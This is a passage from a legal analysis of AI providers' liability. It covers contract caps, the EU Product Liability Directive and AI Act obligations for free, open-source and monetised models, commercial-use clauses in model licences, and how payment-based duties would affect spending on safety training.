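Courts also occasionally refuse to enforce liability caps when the losses are purely financial. In a 1985 case about software for medical laboratories, the contract limited the supplier's liability to the contract price. The software never worked properly, and a federal appeals court let the customer recover losses beyond that limit because the supplier's default was so complete. OpenAI and Anthropic now state in their business terms that the cap applies even if the agreed remedies fail.

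The contract is also weaker when the user is a minor. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but under California law a minor can usually cancel a contract, and if the minor dies, the family can cancel it. Adam Raine's parents could therefore try to cancel his agreement with OpenAI, and his monthly payments would not prevent this.

Strangers never agreed to the terms. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, had no contract with OpenAI that could limit her estate's claim. Relatives of a user who died are in a weaker position, because in California a valid release by the user can also defeat the family's claim over the death.

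A provider can, however, try to pass the cost of a stranger's claim to someone else by contract. Anthropic's consumer terms require individual users, free or paying, to reimburse it for claims arising from their use of Claude, though a court might well refuse to enforce that against an ordinary consumer. OpenAI requires this only of businesses. If a company builds a homework app on OpenAI's API, a stranger can still sue OpenAI over the app, but the business agreement requires the company, which paid for access, to cover OpenAI's costs.

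## How does EU law treat free and monetised models?

For AI products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, EU rules make the manufacturer liable, even without proof of carelessness, if a defect injures someone in the European Union. A contract cannot limit this liability, so caps like those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms will not protect the manufacturer. The rules apply to products supplied in the course of business, whether or not users pay for them.

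The EU's Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that supply AI models, and regulators enforce those duties. Both laws cover free supply in almost identical words, but they treat open-source models differently, and only the AI Act comes with a detailed test of monetisation.

### Software as a product

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear what counted as a product. The new definition includes software. According to a recital (a numbered explanation at the start of an EU law), software includes AI systems and counts as a product whether people install it or use it through the cloud.

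American judges still disagree about whether a hosted chatbot is a product or a service, but the directive largely settles the question in the EU. It does not apply to services as such, but hosting a model does not by itself make it a service.

Recitals help courts interpret a law's articles but do not have the same force. The rule that software is a product is in an article, while much of the detail about free software is only in recitals, which leaves courts more room to disagree about it.

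The directive does not treat information as a product, so nobody can use it to sue over the text of an e-book. A provider might argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. The injured user would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer, and the recital that excludes information also accepts that software can cause damage "through its execution". The user seems to have the better argument if the software miscalculates something, such as a dose of medicine. The argument is weaker if the chatbot repeats a myth found in thousands of books. No court has had a chance to apply the new wording.

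### Free supply in the course of business

Under the directive, a company that supplies a product as part of its business makes it available on the market, even if nobody pays for it. A recital gives two examples of free supply that still counts as commercial: products given away in a sponsoring campaign and products made for a publicly funded service.

The example of public funding echoes a 2001 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *Veedfald v Århus Amtskommune*. Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at a Danish public hospital in November 1990. After surgeons removed the kidney, staff flushed it with a fluid made by another hospital's dispensary. The fluid was defective, an artery became blocked, and the kidney could not be transplanted.

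The local authority that ran both hospitals argued that it was not liable, because the 1985 directive exempted producers who had made a product neither for an economic purpose nor in the course of their business, and Veedfald had paid nothing for his treatment. The Court rejected the argument because making the fluid was still economic in character even though taxpayers had paid for the hospitals, and the hospital was not doing charitable work.

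If a city council offered residents a free chatbot for health advice, the council or its supplier would be in much the same position as the Danish authority. The free plans of ChatGPT and Claude are easier cases because their providers use them to find subscribers or sell advertising. An American claimant might have to show that a free plan resembles a free sample of hair lotion, but a European claimant needs to show only that the company supplied the plan in the course of business.

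Under the directive, files that tell a 3D printer how to make an object, such as those for the Liberator pistol, also count as products if someone develops or supplies them in the course of a commercial activity. Cody Wilson's motives for giving the Liberator files away in 2013 would therefore still matter to a European court, but the court would not have to decide whether a design file is a product.

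### The exception for open-source software

The directive leaves out free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially, because lawmakers did not want to hamper research and innovation. Posting such software on an open repository does not put it on the market unless it is done commercially, and non-profit organisations are normally presumed not to be acting commercially.

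The supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or if it receives personal data in exchange and uses that data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A developer that requires people to register before they download a model, and then sends them marketing emails, would probably lose the exception.

The open-source exception does not protect the provider of a hosted chatbot who keeps its weights private, because that chatbot is not open-source software even if it is free. A university that runs a closed chatbot for volunteers in a study cannot use the exception either, but it may not need to. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market, and the university could argue that it did not do so because it had no commercial activity.

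The hardest case is a company that publishes a model's weights for free download, perhaps without collecting any data, and sells hosted access to the same model. The company would argue that the exception exists to protect such downloads. It could add that businesses write much open-source software, so the exception would protect very little if it disappeared whenever the supplier had a business interest.

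The injured person can reasonably reply that the recital gives price and personal data as cases of commercial supply but does not say they are the only ones. The directive also covers products supplied in a sponsoring campaign, which brings in neither. If the company released the free weights to attract customers to its paid API, the release looks rather like such a campaign. The wording slightly favours the injured person, but the stated purpose favours the company. The point will stay unsettled until the Court of Justice rules on it, and a court may well consider how closely the company tied the release to its paid product.

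A claimant could also argue that an open-weight model is not open-source software. The recital describes software whose source code is openly shared, and developers that publish weights often keep their training data and training code private. This argument would do little against a hobbyist or a university, because they would not have placed the model on the market even if it fell outside the exception.

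### Free parts inside commercial products

If a start-up builds a homework app on a model that a university published free and for no commercial purpose, and a defect in the model injures a pupil, the European Union's directive makes the start-up liable, not the university, because only the start-up put anything on the market. The start-up cannot use the directive to recover the compensation it pays from the university.

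The start-up chose the model, earns money from the app and had the chance to test both, so there is a case for holding it liable even though it did not cause the fault. An American court could reach a similar result by treating the start-up as a commercial distributor.

If a company had released the model commercially, the pupil could claim the whole sum from either business. A small software company can partly protect itself by getting the business that uses its software to agree not to pass the cost back, but this does not affect the pupil's claim.

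The directive also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially as a manufacturer. A business that downloads a model, trains it to stop refusing requests and sells the result would therefore be liable for defects in the altered version. A hobbyist who posted the same altered model for free would probably not be liable, because the supply would not be commercial. The original developer could argue that the defect arose after release. Someone injured by the altered model might then have no claim under the directive against anyone, and would have to prove negligence under national law.

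### Does a subscriber get more?

Anyone harmed by a defective product can claim, so subscribers, free users and bystanders have the same right. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data not used for work. If a free AI agent destroyed someone's family photographs and there was no backup, that person could have a claim. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so the bakery owner who paid a tax penalty because of a chatbot's mistake could not claim under it, with or without a subscription.

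Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large can expect, so a chatbot is not defective merely because a subscriber personally expected more for their money. The directive lists many relevant circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product and which users it is meant for, but not price. The list is not exhaustive, so price could still matter indirectly, for example if a company promoted a $200 plan to nurses as suitable for clinical work.

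The rules on evidence also apply to every claimant. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect was likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works.

Someone else's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If Suzanne Adams's estate had sued under these rules, OpenAI could not have argued for lower damages on the ground that her son killed her. The estate would still have had to show that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect helped cause her death.

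### Control after release

A manufacturer's liability depends more on whether it controls the product than on whether it charges for it. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software still within its control, including from an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A provider can change a hosted model at any time, so it remains responsible for the model whether or not users pay.

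A recital excuses manufacturers when supplying or installing a security update is beyond their control, for example when the owner does not install it. This puts the developer of an open-weight model in a better position than the host, although the definition of control includes the ability to supply updates, which might seem to cover both. This does not excuse a fault that was in the weights at release, if the release was commercial.

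Control also affects which directive applies. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, but the European Union corrected it in May 2026). Copies of Llama 3 that people downloaded in 2024 stay under the 1985 directive. ChatGPT also launched before that date, but an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new supply. Replacing the model behind a chatbot with a much more capable one could well meet that test.

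### Which countries have the new rules?

An EU directive requires each member state to write its rules into national law, and many states are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 states, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026. Twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

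Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November, but Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives the proposed starting date as 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline.

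A person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Someone injured by a chatbot in a member state that is late in implementing the directive may therefore have to rely on the old national law for a while, although judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will differ. The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, but states may sometimes remove this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a survey that the law firm Covington updated in August 2026, lists nine states whose laws or drafts keep the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out.

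AI developers are likely to rely on this defence, because large models sometimes behave in ways that nobody predicted. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not on what the manufacturer knew. A developer that never tested its model therefore cannot rely on its ignorance if other researchers' methods would have found the fault. The old American rule for people who give things away can instead favour a donor who knows less.

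Negligence claims against AI developers remain a matter for national law. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. In October 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) described renewed calls for such a law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided on the issue.

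### The AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It does not give injured people a right to compensation. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to enforce those duties. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts. They concern only the AI Act, so they do not determine what counts as commercial activity under the Product Liability Directive.

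A provider is anyone who develops such a model and places it on the market under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, none of which mentions a price, include offering it through an API, uploading it to a public repository for download and building it into a chatbot on a website.

A model's size matters much more than whether it is free or monetised. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It first proposed a lower threshold but raised it after noticing that the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits that had trained them only for research. It did not think such models were typical of what the Act should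 cover. The change therefore benefited non-commercial developers, but it also benefits companies with equally small models.

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, meaning that it is among the most advanced models and could do damage on a large scale. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold this way. A provider may contest the classification, but the Commission will not accept the argument that the provider has already reduced the risks.

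### What the open-source exemption removes

Providers of some open-source models are exempt from some duties. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. A provider therefore loses the exemption if the licence contains certain terms, such as a ban on commercial use.

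| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Model that qualifies for the open-source exemption | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
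| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

The exemption removes paperwork but no duty to make the model safer, because the AI Act imposes such duties on general-purpose models only when they have systemic risk. The provider of a very powerful model has those duties even if it gives the model away. The Act therefore has a heightened duty of sorts, but the model's capability triggers it rather than payment.

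According to the Commission, publishing a model's weights and architecture makes the model fairly transparent, so there is less need for documentation. The duties on copyright and training content remain because publication does not reveal what the developer trained the model on or how the developer dealt with copyright.

This reasoning is open to doubt where safety is concerned, because a reader cannot tell from the weights which dangerous requests the developer tested. The Product Liability Directive can make the homework start-up pay for a fault in the university's model, but the AI Act does not entitle the start-up to the university's documentation. The start-up can still read about the model's capabilities and limitations, which the public information about an exempt model must include.

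### The monetisation test

An open-source model also loses the exemption if its provider monetises it. Under a recital of the AI Act, the provider may not charge for access, use, modification or distribution. The European Commission interprets monetisation broadly.

- In dual licensing, academics can use the model free, but a business has to pay, or anyone who uses it above a certain scale has to pay.
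- Users must buy support, training or maintenance to get the model, or must pay for technical services without which it would not work.
- Only the provider hosts the model, on a site that charges for access or shows paid advertisements to people who use it free.

The Commission says that data protection is a fundamental right and that nobody can treat personal data as a commodity. But it treats a provider that requires personal data as having monetised the model, unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security and makes no commercial gain. The equivalent exception in the Product Liability Directive is broader, because it also allows a supplier to use data to improve compatibility and interoperability. A developer that collected personal data only to fix compatibility problems could therefore keep the directive's exception and lose the AI Act's exemption.

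Selling optional extras, such as support, plug-ins or a premium version with more advanced features, does not count as monetisation as long as people can still get and use the open model without buying anything. Transactions between microenterprises, the smallest class of business, do not count either.

The allowance for extras makes the test quite generous to large companies. A company can release one model free, sell a better one and keep the exemption for the free model, even if it released the free model only to win customers. The Commission has a reasonable motive for this, since the public still gets an open model. But under the Product Liability Directive, that same purpose might turn the free release into a commercial activity. The company could then be exempt from the AI Act's documentation duties for the model but strictly liable for injuries the model causes.

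The advertising example adds little, because a model that only its provider hosts does not have public weights and so cannot qualify for the exemption anyway. The example is more useful for the case it leaves out, in which people can also download the weights. The provider is then no longer the only host, and a free website with advertisements looks more like an optional extra.

### One model under both laws

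Suppose a non-profit research institute in Lyon trains a language model with 10²⁴ operations, enough for a general-purpose model but too few for the presumption of systemic risk. The model occasionally misplaces the decimal point when it converts a dose of medicine from one unit to another. A father asks it how much of a liquid medicine to give his daughter and follows the answer, and she ends up in hospital.

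At first the institute uploads the weights to a public repository under an open-source licence and asks for nothing in return. The father runs the model on his own computer. The Product Liability Directive does not apply, because the institute is not engaged in commercial activity. The daughter could sue the institute under France's general law of fault, but she would have to show that it was careless, for instance that its staff had noticed the defect and published the model anyway.

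Under the AI Act, the institute qualifies for the open-source exemption, so its only obligations concern copyright and the summary of training content. It might argue that it owes neither, because the Act's definition of placing a model on the market requires a commercial activity. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include an upload to a public repository, but it wants each case assessed on its facts, so the argument is open.

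The institute then launches a free website where anyone can talk to the model, funds it with advertising, and keeps the weights available to download. If the father uses the website, his daughter can claim under the directive without proving carelessness, even though nobody in the family has paid anything. The institute's non-profit status does not exempt it, because it now supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home has a less certain claim. The institute would argue that the download is unrelated to the advertising, while the injured person would argue that each helps to promote the other.

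The institute probably keeps its exemption under the AI Act despite the website, as long as people can still download the weights without paying or providing personal data. If the institute kept the weights of its next version private, the exemption would not cover that version.

Finally, the institute closes the free website and charges €15 a month for access. It also starts charging businesses for the weights, which academics still get free. The daughter's claim over an answer from the website is the same as when advertisers paid, because she can expect the same safety. Charging businesses strengthens the position of a person hurt by a copy that a business bought, because a price makes that supply clearly commercial.

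The institute also loses the exemption under the AI Act, since the Commission treats dual licensing as monetisation. It must now write technical documentation and share information with companies that build on the model. The documentation could help an injured person, because a court can order a manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, such as a record of the tests on dosage.

An institute in Boston would also have to appoint a representative in the EU. The directive makes a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative liable alongside the manufacturer, and defines the representative as someone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks. A representative under the AI Act appears to fit that definition, though no court has decided the point. If it does, charging for a model could give the daughter a defendant in Europe whom she would not otherwise have.

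## What do commercial-use clauses in model licences do to responsibility?

A commercial-use clause is a licence term that forbids business use, charges for it or adds conditions to it. Many open-weight models come with one, and the institute in Lyon used one when it charged businesses for its weights but let academics have them free. These clauses settle only what the licensee (whoever uses the model under the licence) owes the developer, and a person injured by the model is usually neither of them. The clauses therefore don't usually settle whether a company owes that person a heavier duty of care once it outgrows the free terms, or whether a developer does once it starts to collect royalties.

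### What the clauses demand

The strictest clauses allow only non-commercial use. The Chinese company MiniMax put one in the licence for its M2.7 model. According to BestHub, free use covers "personal research, learning or local experimentation". Commercial users need MiniMax's prior written permission and must display the words "Built with MiniMax M2.7".

Several developers chose a revenue threshold in 2026. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a licence clause that covers "Model as a Service" businesses, which sell access to models on their own computers. If such a company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months, it "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using the model commercially. Moonshot still released the weights of its flagship Kimi K3.1 Pro in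 November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Two large American companies followed with similar terms. Meta's October licence for Muse Spark Open requires a business that sells hosted access to the model to sign a separate contract with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months. Developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software pay nothing, according to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December with a $20 million threshold that also applies only to hosts. Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, points out that this threshold covers the whole corporate group's revenue, not just revenue from Ergo, so a conglomerate with a small hosting business would soon exceed it. The blog Interconnected calls Moonshot's threshold "comically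 low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

Meta's older Llama licences set a threshold based on user numbers instead. Fortune (2023) reported that any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for a licence. Meta kept that figure through Llama 4 and can refuse permission. Belshaw, in *Llama 3 is only free to use until monthly active users exceed*, asks whether "users" means registered users or everyone who visits a website. For a small company, the date matters more than this definition. Because the threshold applies to the month before release, a start-up that reaches 700 million users years later does not need permission for that version.

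Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 adds one paragraph to the MIT licence, a short standard text for open-source software. The added paragraph requires only attribution. A company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 in the product. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to a mailing list about open-source licences, Duan (2025) asked whether the clause covers someone who only uses Kimi to clean data for training another model, and how to count users when a licensee passes the model on to others.

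Other developers require credit from companies of every size. Meta requires a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label on products that use the model. An older MiniMax licence also requires a label, and anyone who uses MiniMax's model to improve another model and then distributes the result must put "MiniMax" at the start of the new model's name.

Some licences have no terms triggered by commercial use. Meta released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence in August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). This standard open-source licence grants "no-charge, royalty-free" permission to both businesses and hobbyists.

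| Type of clause | Example | Trigger | What the licensee must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial use only | MiniMax M2.7 | Any commercial use | Get written permission and display a label |
| Free below a revenue level | Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open, Ergo | Selling hosted access, with company revenue above $20 million in 12 months | Sign a separate agreement, which may involve payment |
| Permission above a number of users | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | More than 700 million monthly users just before the model's release | Request a licence, which Meta may refuse |
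| Attribution above a certain scale | Kimi K2 | More than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the model's name |
| Permissive | Muse Glimmer | None | Nothing extra |

### Safety conditions apply at any size

None of these triggers requires the licensee to do more safety work. A host that passes $20 million in revenue does not have to test Kimi K3 again, filter its answers or check its users' ages. A separate agreement could add such conditions, but companies rarely publish these contracts. The terms that Databricks, an American data company, sets for customers who use Kimi models on its platform give a small hint of Moonshot's priorities. They bar customers from using the models to build competing ones and from removing notices or attribution, and both bans protect Moonshot's business.

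The thresholds also don't track danger well enough for a court to use them as a measure of care. A supermarket group that sells a small amount of model hosting would be over the revenue limit in the Ergo licence. A companion app with millions of teenage users and $5 million in revenue would be under it, and the clause would not apply to the app anyway unless it sold access to the model itself.

Developers put their safety conditions in behavioural-use terms, which ban particular uses whether or not the licensee makes money. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025* reproduces Meta's rules for Llama 4, which apply to anyone who will "access or use" the model. Muse Spark Open's licence bans military and critical infrastructure uses, so a charity that used the model to run a water treatment plant would break the licence, just as a utility company would.

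Ergo's terms come closest to setting a standard of care. Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users when someone uses the model for consequential decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. According to Cornelißen, this applies whatever the user's revenue. A volunteer who builds a free medical chatbot on Ergo must therefore test it, while a bank that uses Ergo only to tidy its own code does not have to. That seems a much better way to allocate safety work than a revenue threshold, because it depends on the harm a mistake could do.

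These conditions are hard to enforce, however. Amazon forbids anyone to deliberately circumvent Ergo's safeguards, but by the day after the release people had posted versions with the safeguards removed, and Amazon may never learn who all of those people are.

The developer's own safety work comes before any commercial-use clause applies. Riley explains that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the open version has to work without the protections around Meta's own services. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes the extra training as a response to the particular risks of open weights. A student who downloads the model free and a host that signs a paid agreement get the same weights, and so the same safety training.

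### What a licence can shift, and onto whom

A licence can shift a lot of risk between its parties. The MIT licence supplies software "as is", excludes implied warranties and disclaims the authors' liability for damages. Moonshot only added an attribution paragraph to that text for Kimi K2, so the exclusions are the same for a hobbyist and for a company with 200 million users. The company must display the model's name but still gets no promise of quality.

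If a start-up pays compensation to an injured customer, this exclusion makes it hard for the start-up to recover the money from the developer, even if the fault was in the weights. Some licences go further, such as the Llama licences, which require the licensee to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over the licensee's use of the model. The value of that promise to Meta depends on how much money the licensee has.

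The Apache licence connects a fee with responsibility only for people who pass the software on. They may charge for a warranty or for accepting liability, but only on their own behalf, and they must protect the original developers from any resulting claims. A company could download Muse Glimmer and sell it to hospitals with a guarantee of accuracy, and that guarantee would bind the company but not Meta. The hospitals would get a stronger obligation for their payment because the seller chose to offer one.

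There is a fair argument for putting most of the risk on the licensee. Amazon (2026) reports that customers say open weights put them in control of their AI, and whoever controls a model can test it for their intended use and add safeguards. The argument is weaker for faults already in the weights, which a small licensee has little chance of finding.

The law also limits the effect of these exclusions, and the limits vary between countries. Cornelißen notes that Ergo's licence does not specify which country's law governs it or which courts hear disputes. Licensees in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK contract with an Amazon company in Luxembourg. If a Polish start-up challenged a term in the licence, a court would first have to work out which law applied.

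A licence cannot take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. Suppose a pupil follows dangerous instructions from a homework app built on Llama 4. The pupil's contract, if there is one, is with the app's owner. Meta's policy purports to bind everyone who uses the model, but a court is unlikely to find that a child accepted a document that nobody showed them. The app's owner cannot rely on Meta's exclusion of liability either, because it protects Meta, not the owner.

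A licence can be hard to enforce even against people who use the weights directly. Software licences rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, which are numbers that a computer calculated and no human wrote. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely mainly on contract, so it might have no claim against someone who got a copy from a file-sharing site and never accepted the terms.

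Although a licence does not bind the injured person, it can still be evidence in their case. According to Cornelißen, Amazon says that it did not intend, design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. If a recruiter uses Ergo for this, an applicant could cite that statement to show that the recruiter was careless, and Amazon could cite it in its own defence. But a ban on a dangerous use can also count against the developer, because it shows that the developer foresaw the use. The injured person could then ask why the developer did not also train the model to refuse.

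Breaking a licence does not automatically make a licensee negligent towards other people. A company that sells a product built on MiniMax M2.7 without permission has wronged MiniMax, but the missing permission doesn't make the product more dangerous. If the volunteer with the medical chatbot skipped the testing that Ergo's terms require, that would be much better evidence of carelessness, because the requirement is meant to prevent the kind of harm an untested chatbot could cause.

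### Do royalties make the developer a distributor?

Strict product liability in the United States applies to suppliers that provide a product in a commercial transaction, and a royalty makes a transaction plainly commercial. If a court accepted that model weights are a product, a developer that licensed them to a host for a fee would have little chance of arguing successfully that it had merely shared them.

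A royalty would change less than it seems to for most of the companies in the table, because their free releases already have a commercial side. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 on its own computers for $3 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $15 per million output tokens. Willison counted seven other providers offering the model within hours of its release, most of them at the same price. Someone injured by a free copy could argue that Moonshot gave the weights away to promote its paid service. A royalty would make far more difference for a university that sells nothing else.

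Courts have dealt with companies that collect royalties on products they did not make, such as brand owners that license their name to a manufacturer and are then sued by an injured customer. Collecting a royalty does not by itself make the brand owner liable. According to the official commentary in the third Restatement, a trademark licensor is strictly liable if it participates substantially in designing, making or distributing the product. In *Torres v. Goodyear* (1990), the Arizona Supreme Court allowed such a claim over a tyre that a related company had made under licence, because Goodyear had played a significant part in the tyre's production.

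Unlike a brand owner, a model developer made the part that it licenses, so it can be responsible for a defect in the weights even if it receives no royalty. The comparison with brand owners is more useful for faults in what the licensee built around the model, such as a missing age check in a companion app. Under the reasoning in the brand cases, a developer that only collects a royalty should not be liable for that fault, but one that helps to design the app might be. Judge Conway took a similar approach to Google in Garcia's case.

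Some licences also require attribution. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a company counts as a product's manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name on the product. Meta's label, "Built with Muse Spark Open", probably does not go that far, since it describes an ingredient. But it shows an injured person whose model was involved, and therefore whom else to sue, which is otherwise hard to find out. Meta's label helps users of small and large apps alike, whereas Moonshot's clause for Kimi K2 helps only users of very successful products.

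### Which clauses cost a model its open-source status in the EU

Most commercial-use clauses cost a developer the AI Act's open-source exemption. Paragraphs 76 to 84 of the guidelines from the European Commission set out what the licence may and may not contain, and give four examples of terms that disqualify it:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use;
- bans on distributing the model or parts of it;
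- restrictions that start above a certain number of users, such as having to get an additional licence;
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

MiniMax M2.7's terms fall under the first, the Llama licences under the third, and the agreements that large hosts of Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open and Ergo must sign fall under the fourth. It makes no difference that most people never reach the thresholds.

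Kimi K2 is a harder case. Its clause applies only above a certain number of users, but the Commission accepts attribution as a condition, and a company that passes Moonshot's threshold can keep using the model without asking permission. The clause is therefore probably acceptable. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence should raise no difficulty.

The licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but the Commission allows terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular groups. A ban on using a model to design explosives should be allowed. Muse Spark Open's ban on all critical infrastructure uses is more doubtful, since it seems to cover an electricity company that only wants the model to summarise meetings. That licence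 also fails for other reasons. Developers may verify users' identities for safety, as long as they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

A developer can forbid dangerous uses and keep the AI Act's exemption from documentation duties, but loses it by forbidding commercial use. The extra documents it must then provide could help companies that build on the model to find faults. This is the only case where a commercial-use clause leads to something like extra care, and the duty comes from the AI Act, not from any licence. If a model has systemic risk, the duties apply whatever its licence, and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, may well be such a model.

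### A start-up that grows past the threshold

Suppose a start-up in Ohio runs an unaltered copy of Kimi K3 on rented computers and sells access to small businesses. Its revenue is $9 million a year, so it owes Moonshot nothing. One customer uses the service for a free app about wild food. A woman photographs a mushroom, the app identifies it as edible, and she eats it and spends two weeks in hospital.

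She could sue the app's owner, the start-up and Moonshot in negligence. A court would ask whether each of them owed her a duty and took reasonable care, given what it knew or should have known. The app's owner chose to offer advice that could poison people, and should have tested it. The start-up and Moonshot would say that they supplied a general tool and could not have anticipated this use. The licence does not affect her claim, because she never agreed to it.

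Eighteen months later, the start-up's revenue passes $20 million. It must now reach an agreement with Moonshot before it uses Kimi K3 "for any commercial purpose", which on a plain reading covers the start-up's other products as well as its hosting. Moonshot can ask for a fee or refuse. If the start-up carries on without an agreement, Moonshot can sue it.

The later agreement doesn't change the woman's claim. Courts judge care by the circumstances at the time, so she cannot use the agreement to show that the start-up owed her more when she ate the mushroom. Nor could the start-up have argued that it was too small to owe her reasonable care. The agreement may change who finally pays, because Moonshot might insist that the start-up cover the cost of any claims against Moonshot, including old ones. The woman could still sue Moonshot and leave the two companies to argue about reimbursement. A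 larger start-up is also more likely to have the money to pay her.

If the app then poisons a second person, the start-up will find it harder to defend itself, because it knew about the first poisoning and could have told the app's owner or blocked questions about wild mushrooms. The same would be true if its revenue had stayed at $9 million. Moonshot may be in a similar position, since it might have first heard of the start-up and the accident during the negotiations, and so would start to receive money and know about the danger at about the same time. The knowledge would strengthen a negligence claim more than the money would, though the money would help a claimant who relied on strict liability.

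With another model, the growth might not have affected the licence. Under the Llama licences, only the number of users just before the release matters. If the start-up had built the mushroom app itself and never sold access to the model, the clause in Kimi K3's licence would not have applied, however much it earned. If it had used Kimi K2, it would have had to display the model's name only once it earned more than $20 million in a month.

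If the start-up launched its service in Germany in 2027, the woman could rely on the new product liability rules and might not have to prove carelessness. Moonshot would reply that the older law governs any claim against it, because it put Kimi K3 on the market in July 2026, before the new rules applied.

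## How would a duty tied to payment change spending on safety training?

A duty owed only to paying users would probably lead providers to spend less on safety training. One training run protects everyone who uses a model, but the provider would avoid compensation only for injuries to paying users. The size of the cut would depend on how many users pay, what the training costs and how often injured people win their cases. A rule that kept the ordinary duty to free users and added a stricter one for subscribers could instead increase spending.

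### How liability affects care

In the standard economic account, a company takes a precaution when the precaution costs less than the liability it avoids. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a $25 chainsaw guard that prevents $100 of accident losses. A manufacturer that has to pay for injuries will fit the guard because doing so saves it $75.

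*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) expresses the same idea in symbols. If a company spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. Under strict liability the company pays both parts, so its cheapest level of care is also the best for society. Under negligence, if the court sets its standard at the best level, the company's cheapest option is to meet it and owe nothing.

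In theory, then, negligence and strict liability lead to the same amount of care but different amounts of the risky activity. Some accidents happen even when a company is careful. Under negligence, the victims bear those losses, so the company has no reason to include them in its prices, and people do too much of the risky activity. Under strict liability, the company pays, so it may raise its price or stop offering a dangerous feature, such as advice on doses of medicine.

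The effect on spending depends on the provider having to pay for the harm. If a rule lets only subscribers claim compensation, the provider has no financial reason to prevent harm to free users unless that harm costs it money in some other way.

### One training run, eleven million users
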